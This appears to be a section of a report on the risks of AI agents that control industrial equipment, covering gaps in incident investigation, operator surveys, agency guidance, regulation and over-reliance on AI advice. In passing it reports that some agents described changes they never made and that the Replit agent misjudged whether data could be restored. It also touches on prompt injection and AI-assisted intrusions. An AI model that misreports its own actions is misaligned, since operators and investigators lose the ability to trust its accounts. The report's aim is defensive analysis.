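If an agent shares an engineer's account, the control system's log may show only that the account changed a set point, not whether a person or the agent gave the order. To find out why the agent gave the order, investigators need the text it had read at that moment, which the company may not have kept. Running the agent again may not reproduce the order, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and the supplier may have changed the model since. The agent's explanation is also weak evidence. The Replit agent was wrong about whether the data could be restored, and some of Joo and Kim's agents reported changes they had never made.

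Airliners carry crash-protected recorders, and international rules require an investigation after a fatal crash, yet investigators still disagree about why the Ethiopian aircraft's sensor failed. In their final report, Ethiopia's investigators blamed electrical faults dating from the aircraft's manufacture, while the US National Transportation Safety Board considers a bird strike more likely. Few pumping stations have a comparable recorder. The Mexican intrusion is well documented only because Gambit recovered the intruder's files. Without those files, the utility might have seen a series of failed logins and been unable to tell that AI was behind them.

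Companies may also find the cause but not disclose it, because disclosure risks lawsuits and embarrassment. Rules on reporting cyber incidents may not apply when an agent makes a mistake without an attacker. Official lists may not supply the missing information, given the errors that GAO found in the Coast Guard's records. Reports within a company can also omit important facts. The Lion Air crew that survived the first MCAS failure wrote a report but left out the fact that would have helped the next crew most.

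Because of these gaps, an absence of published incidents is weaker evidence that incidents are rare. If incidents occur independently at a constant rate, and none has occurred in *n* years of operation, the true rate is below about 3/*n* a year with 95% confidence. For example, if 500 agents with control of equipment had each run for two years without an incident, the rate would probably be below 3 per 1,000 agent-years. But if people recognise and publish only a fraction *d* of incidents, and none has been published, the limit rises to 3/(*nd*). With one in ten published, it would be 30 per 1,000 agent-years, or one incident every 33 years for each agent.

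Nobody has published data on how many agents can move equipment, how long they have run or what they are allowed to do. There is also no published estimate of the share of incidents that become public. If very few such agents exist, the lack of confirmed cases would be expected even if each agent were quite dangerous.

Deaths or a large explosion would bring in outside investigators, who would probably learn that an agent had been in control even if they could not explain its decision. The public record is therefore fairly good evidence that operators' agents have not yet caused a major disaster, but much weaker evidence that they have not caused accidents a company can clean up by itself, such as overflowing tanks and damaged pumps.

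## Surveys of operators and official assessments

Several surveys in 2026 covered how industrial companies use AI, but none counted the agents that can move equipment. Their headline figures range from 5% to 70%, largely because the questions differed.

### How many operators use AI

In Claroty's *The Global State of Operational Security 2026* (2026), 70% of respondents said AI plays some role in their operational environments, the highest figure among the surveys, but only a little over one in ten rely on it extensively. RCR Wireless (2026) reported on a Cisco survey in which 61% of industrial organisations ran AI in live operations, though only 20% considered their systems mature.

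The security training organisation SANS asked about narrower uses in the survey behind its *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026). *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (Markovic, 2026) reports that 37% had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. The lowest figure comes from a survey by the analyst firm Takepoint Research, announced in Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), and concerns AI agents that help with security, not those that run equipment.

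| Survey | Respondents | Commercial interest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claroty | 2,000 managers and executives in over 40 countries | Claroty sells secure access and other industrial security products | 70% use AI in operational environments |
| Cisco | Over 1,000 OT decision-makers in 19 countries | Cisco sells network equipment | 61% use AI in live operations |
| SANS | Industrial organisations, number not given | SANS presented the results with OPSWAT, a security company | 37% use or are piloting AI for automation, optimisation or process control |
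| Takepoint | People who filled in an online form, number not given | Two security companies, Nozomi and BlastWave, were sponsors | 5.0% use AI agents for industrial security, and 16.2% are piloting them |

All of Claroty's respondents make or influence decisions about buying technology. An executive at head office might count a chatbot that summarises maintenance reports as AI use, while an engineer asked about process control would not. Takepoint's respondents chose to take part, so the survey probably attracted people interested in the subject. Its form, Takepoint Research's *AI in OT Cybersecurity Industry Survey 2026* (2026), included the promise "No vendor agenda", although BlastWave sells products that control access to industrial networks.

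Neither these surveys nor the Terminal Industry Committee's survey of ports can be used to estimate how many ports, ships or waterworks have an AI agent controlling equipment.

### How many let AI send commands

The SANS results come closest to measuring over-permissioned AI. Markovic reports that in 26% of operational deployments, the AI can write data or commands to the control system, usually through the cloud. In another 26%, respondents did not know whether it could.

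If these percentages applied to all of the 37% that use or are piloting AI, about 10% of organisations would have AI that can write to a control system. Counting every uncertain case would raise that to 19%. The true share may be lower, because the 37% includes pilots and the 26% covers only operational deployments. "Write" can also mean storing a forecast in a database instead of changing a set point. The AI may also be a conventional optimisation model with no language model.

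The uncertainty arises because typically one company supplies the AI, another hosts it in the cloud and a third makes the control equipment, and nobody documents what the combined system can do. A waterworks cannot then apply least privilege, because it does not know what access it has granted. Similarly, only 11.9% of Takepoint's respondents had formally mapped and reviewed which AI decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or the continuity of operations.

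There is less evidence on whether people approve AI's actions. Takepoint Research asked whether companies had a defined procedure for involving people in decisions that could affect physical processes, but the sponsors' announcement leaves out the answers. Takepoint defined an agent as "AI that can take actions without step-by-step human instruction", which could describe both an agent that works alone and one that needs approval before its final action. None of the survey's 12 main questions concerned the permissions of the account an agent uses.

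Darktrace's *Cybersecurity Operations* gives figures on human approval, but for office security teams. In two groups of security staff, 9% had AI that could act independently and about 60% had AI that could act with human approval. Among executives, 18% believed their AI was highly autonomous. Darktrace, which sells security software, suggests that executives may misunderstand what happens in practice. An industrial survey could therefore also get different answers from managers and control-room staff.

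Industrial Equipment News reported that 74% of respondents in one study expected AI agents to manage between 11% and 50% of routine production decisions by 2028. This result is a record of opinion, and forecasts that AI will cause a major outage by a particular year should also be treated as opinion, however many executives agree with them.

### Survey answers and recorded incidents

Surveys also suggest that attacks on industrial sites are far more common than public records show. In Claroty's survey, 58% of respondents, or about 1,160 people, reported a cyberattack that affected their operations in the past year. Waterfall Security's *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (2026) counted only 57 publicly recorded incidents with physical effects in heavy industry and critical infrastructure during 2025, down from 76 in 2024.

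Companies keep many incidents private, and the two sources also define incidents differently. Waterfall counts incidents with physical effects, while Claroty's respondents could include an attack that locked a planner's computer. The true number is probably between the two figures, and neither measures how often AI was involved.

SANS asked about AI more directly, and 58% of respondents said they had seen adaptive malware designed to evade industrial security tools. Respondents may have had trouble judging this, because a company can see that malware got past its tools without knowing whether the malware adapted by itself, and never sees malware that evades detection completely. Recovered attack files, such as those Dragos examined, are better evidence of what AI contributed.

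### What the seven countries' agencies recommend

CISA's joint guidance of December 2025 has four principles for operators: understanding AI's risks, assessing whether it suits the particular plant, setting up governance and testing, and building in oversight and failsafes. The second principle includes asking whether an established technology would be enough. For example, a waterworks that wants a warning when its tank is nearly full probably needs only a float switch.

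CISA warns that a model can only be as effective as its training data. Old equipment and incompatible formats make industrial data hard to collect, and records may contain few examples of rare but dangerous situations. CISA therefore wants people who know the plant to help prepare the data. In the SANS survey, very few respondents named poor data quality as a main obstacle to using AI for defence. Respondents may have good data, or they may not have examined it closely.

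The guidance mentions prompt injection only briefly, as an example of an AI-specific risk. Its relevant measures are general ones, such as access control, auditing, testing, and inspection of prompts and outputs. A year later, the FBI warned more specifically about the danger of letting a system that reads outside material change records or settings.

The agencies' firmest position is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial environments. They reason that AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information. "Safety" means protecting people and property from physical harm. This position applies to deciding whether to shut down an overheating pump, for example, but not to summarising the pump's manual for the engineer who decides.

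CISA also advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. For systems that only make recommendations, staff can use the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. The agency also recommends logging AI actions under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines, which would help investigators tell an agent's commands from an engineer's.

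Any process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should decide in advance how poor the AI's output must be before they switch. Many may not be ready to run manually. Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack, but their engineers aren’t so sure*, reports on a separate SANS survey of 696 practitioners. Only 15% said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours without central control, and 40% did not know. Every respondent in a smaller sample of security chiefs expected operations to continue through a complete compromise of the office network.

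The situation in that question is harder than switching off an AI system, which would normally leave the SCADA system working. At the waterworks, the controller could keep the tank at a fixed set point while staff replaced a faulty forecasting model. But if an attacker had also compromised the controller, operators would need manual skills that few companies seem to have tested. Plant managers and front-line staff were required to take part in only 58% of the leaders' emergency exercises.

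### What the recommendations rest on

The agencies base their recommendations on engineering judgement and cite no incident or experiment to support them, though evidence from elsewhere supports several of the recommendations. BP, Australian infrastructure organisations and five companies that sell network or security products contributed to the document.

| Recommendation | Agencies' reason | Evidence from elsewhere |
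|---|---|---|
| Keep language models out of safety decisions | They can give plausible but false answers | Good in simulation: a single agent completed only 66% of a reactor procedure, without any attack |
| Check AI output against other sensors | Staff need to recognise invalid output | Good: independent meters cut unsafe approvals from 95% to 3% in Xia's simulated grid, and a comparison of two sensors would probably have prevented the Boeing 737 MAX crashes |
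| Protect training data | Poor data makes a poor model | Good on recorded data: 1% contamination badly damaged some water-plant detectors |
| Keep a person involved in control | Problems can escalate unnoticed | Mixed: a person can recognise an order nobody requested, but may approve a harmful one on the basis of a false reading |
| Send data out of the plant without giving AI permanent access | The AI could become a way in for attackers | Indirect: inspectors found port terminals with little separation between office and operating systems |
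| Be able to bypass the AI | AI adds new ways for a plant to fail | Indirect: one Lion Air crew regained control by switching off the motor that the faulty software was driving |

This evidence does not show how much each measure would reduce accidents at a real plant, because the grid simulation used deliberately difficult cases and the aircraft had no AI.

### Advice and binding rules

The joint guidance is voluntary. So are the guidance on AI agents that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners issued in May 2026 and the FBI's recommendations of December 2026. An operator can ignore all of them without breaking a rule, unless a law requires the same precaution.

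The US Coast Guard's new cyber security rules require US-flagged ships and regulated port facilities to apply least privilege to administrator and other privileged accounts on both office and industrial systems. An AI agent that runs under such an account should fall within this requirement, although the rules do not single out AI. Owners have until July 2027 to submit their cyber security plans.

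Mandatory standards for the North American power grid require companies to grant electronic access to important systems based on need, but they mainly address employees and contractors. US law requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess the risks to their computer systems. That law doesn't limit what an AI agent may control.

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The list does not include ports or ships. Developers of high-risk systems must take measures against data poisoning and design the systems so that people can oversee them. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

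In its 2025 survey, SANS found that regulated sites had about as many incidents as others but almost 50% fewer financial and safety impacts. This suggests that binding rules may help, but it doesn't prove it, because regulated companies may be larger and have more money for security. The result also concerns industrial security in general, not AI.

### A government testbed without results

Regulators and operators could better set limits on an agent if they knew when it fails. In July 2026, the US Department of Energy's office for energy security and emergency response, CESER (2026), announced Stormbreaker, a testbed for finding this out. CESER developed it with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to test language models and agents in power systems and other industrial environments.

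Stormbreaker supports two kinds of test. In configuration transfer, researchers change one or more parts of a system, such as the agent's instructions, its tools or the simulated plant, and measure the effect. In limit discovery, they make a task steadily harder until the agent fails. A grid company might start with one overloaded line, then add a second and a third.

This approach is sensible because an agent's behaviour depends on much more than its model. In Habdank's lunar habitat, for example, one model's response to an attack depended on how its instructions described the sender of the messages, which a score for the model alone would not have shown.

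CESER's announcement contains no test results, so Stormbreaker is not yet evidence that agents are safe or unsafe. Stormbreaker is meant to assess how well AI can attack or defend a network, so even a good score for finding intruders would not show that an agent can safely run a pump.

### When advice becomes a habit

The joint guidance is arguably too cautious about AI that only gives advice. In CISA's example of a maintenance system with read-only access, the recommended precautions include live monitoring, outlier detection, complete logs and simulated attacks. A small waterworks might decide that the system is not worth the trouble and continue to miss early signs of pump failure.

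Slow decisions also carry risks. DOE Office of Science (2026) presents GridMind, Argonne National Laboratory's grid assistant, as a way to bring separate simulations together and give operators recommendations when they need to act quickly. Krans and Idzikowski (2026) argue in *Agentic AI in OT* that dashboards alone rarely lead to effective action, and they favour software that can start corrective actions itself. This would give AI more of the authority that the case for advisory systems depends on withholding.

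The opposing concern is that people may follow advice without checking it. Industrial Cyber's *AI adoption in OT security is accelerating faster than governance* (2026) identifies the immediate problem as the influence of AI alerts, risk scores and recommendations on staff, not autonomous control. This is the editors' judgement rather than a survey finding, because they wrote it in their brief for an article on the Takepoint survey before the results came out. CISA likewise warns that staff who rely on AI may miss dangers that the AI misses, and may gradually lose the skill to run equipment without it.

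Older research on automation supports this concern. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some volunteers in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was usually right. These volunteers did worse at monitoring than those without the aid. They missed events the aid did not report, and sometimes followed its wrong advice even though fully reliable instruments contradicted it. The experiment did not involve language models, whose fluent explanations could make errors easier or harder to spot.

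Suppose an AI agent recommends 500 set-point changes a year at the waterworks, and 10 of them are wrong. An operator who catches nine of the errors lets one through. If months of good advice have made the operator careless enough to catch only one, nine get through, almost as many as if the agent had changed the set points itself. The agent's account would still be read-only, and a survey would still record that a human approves every change.
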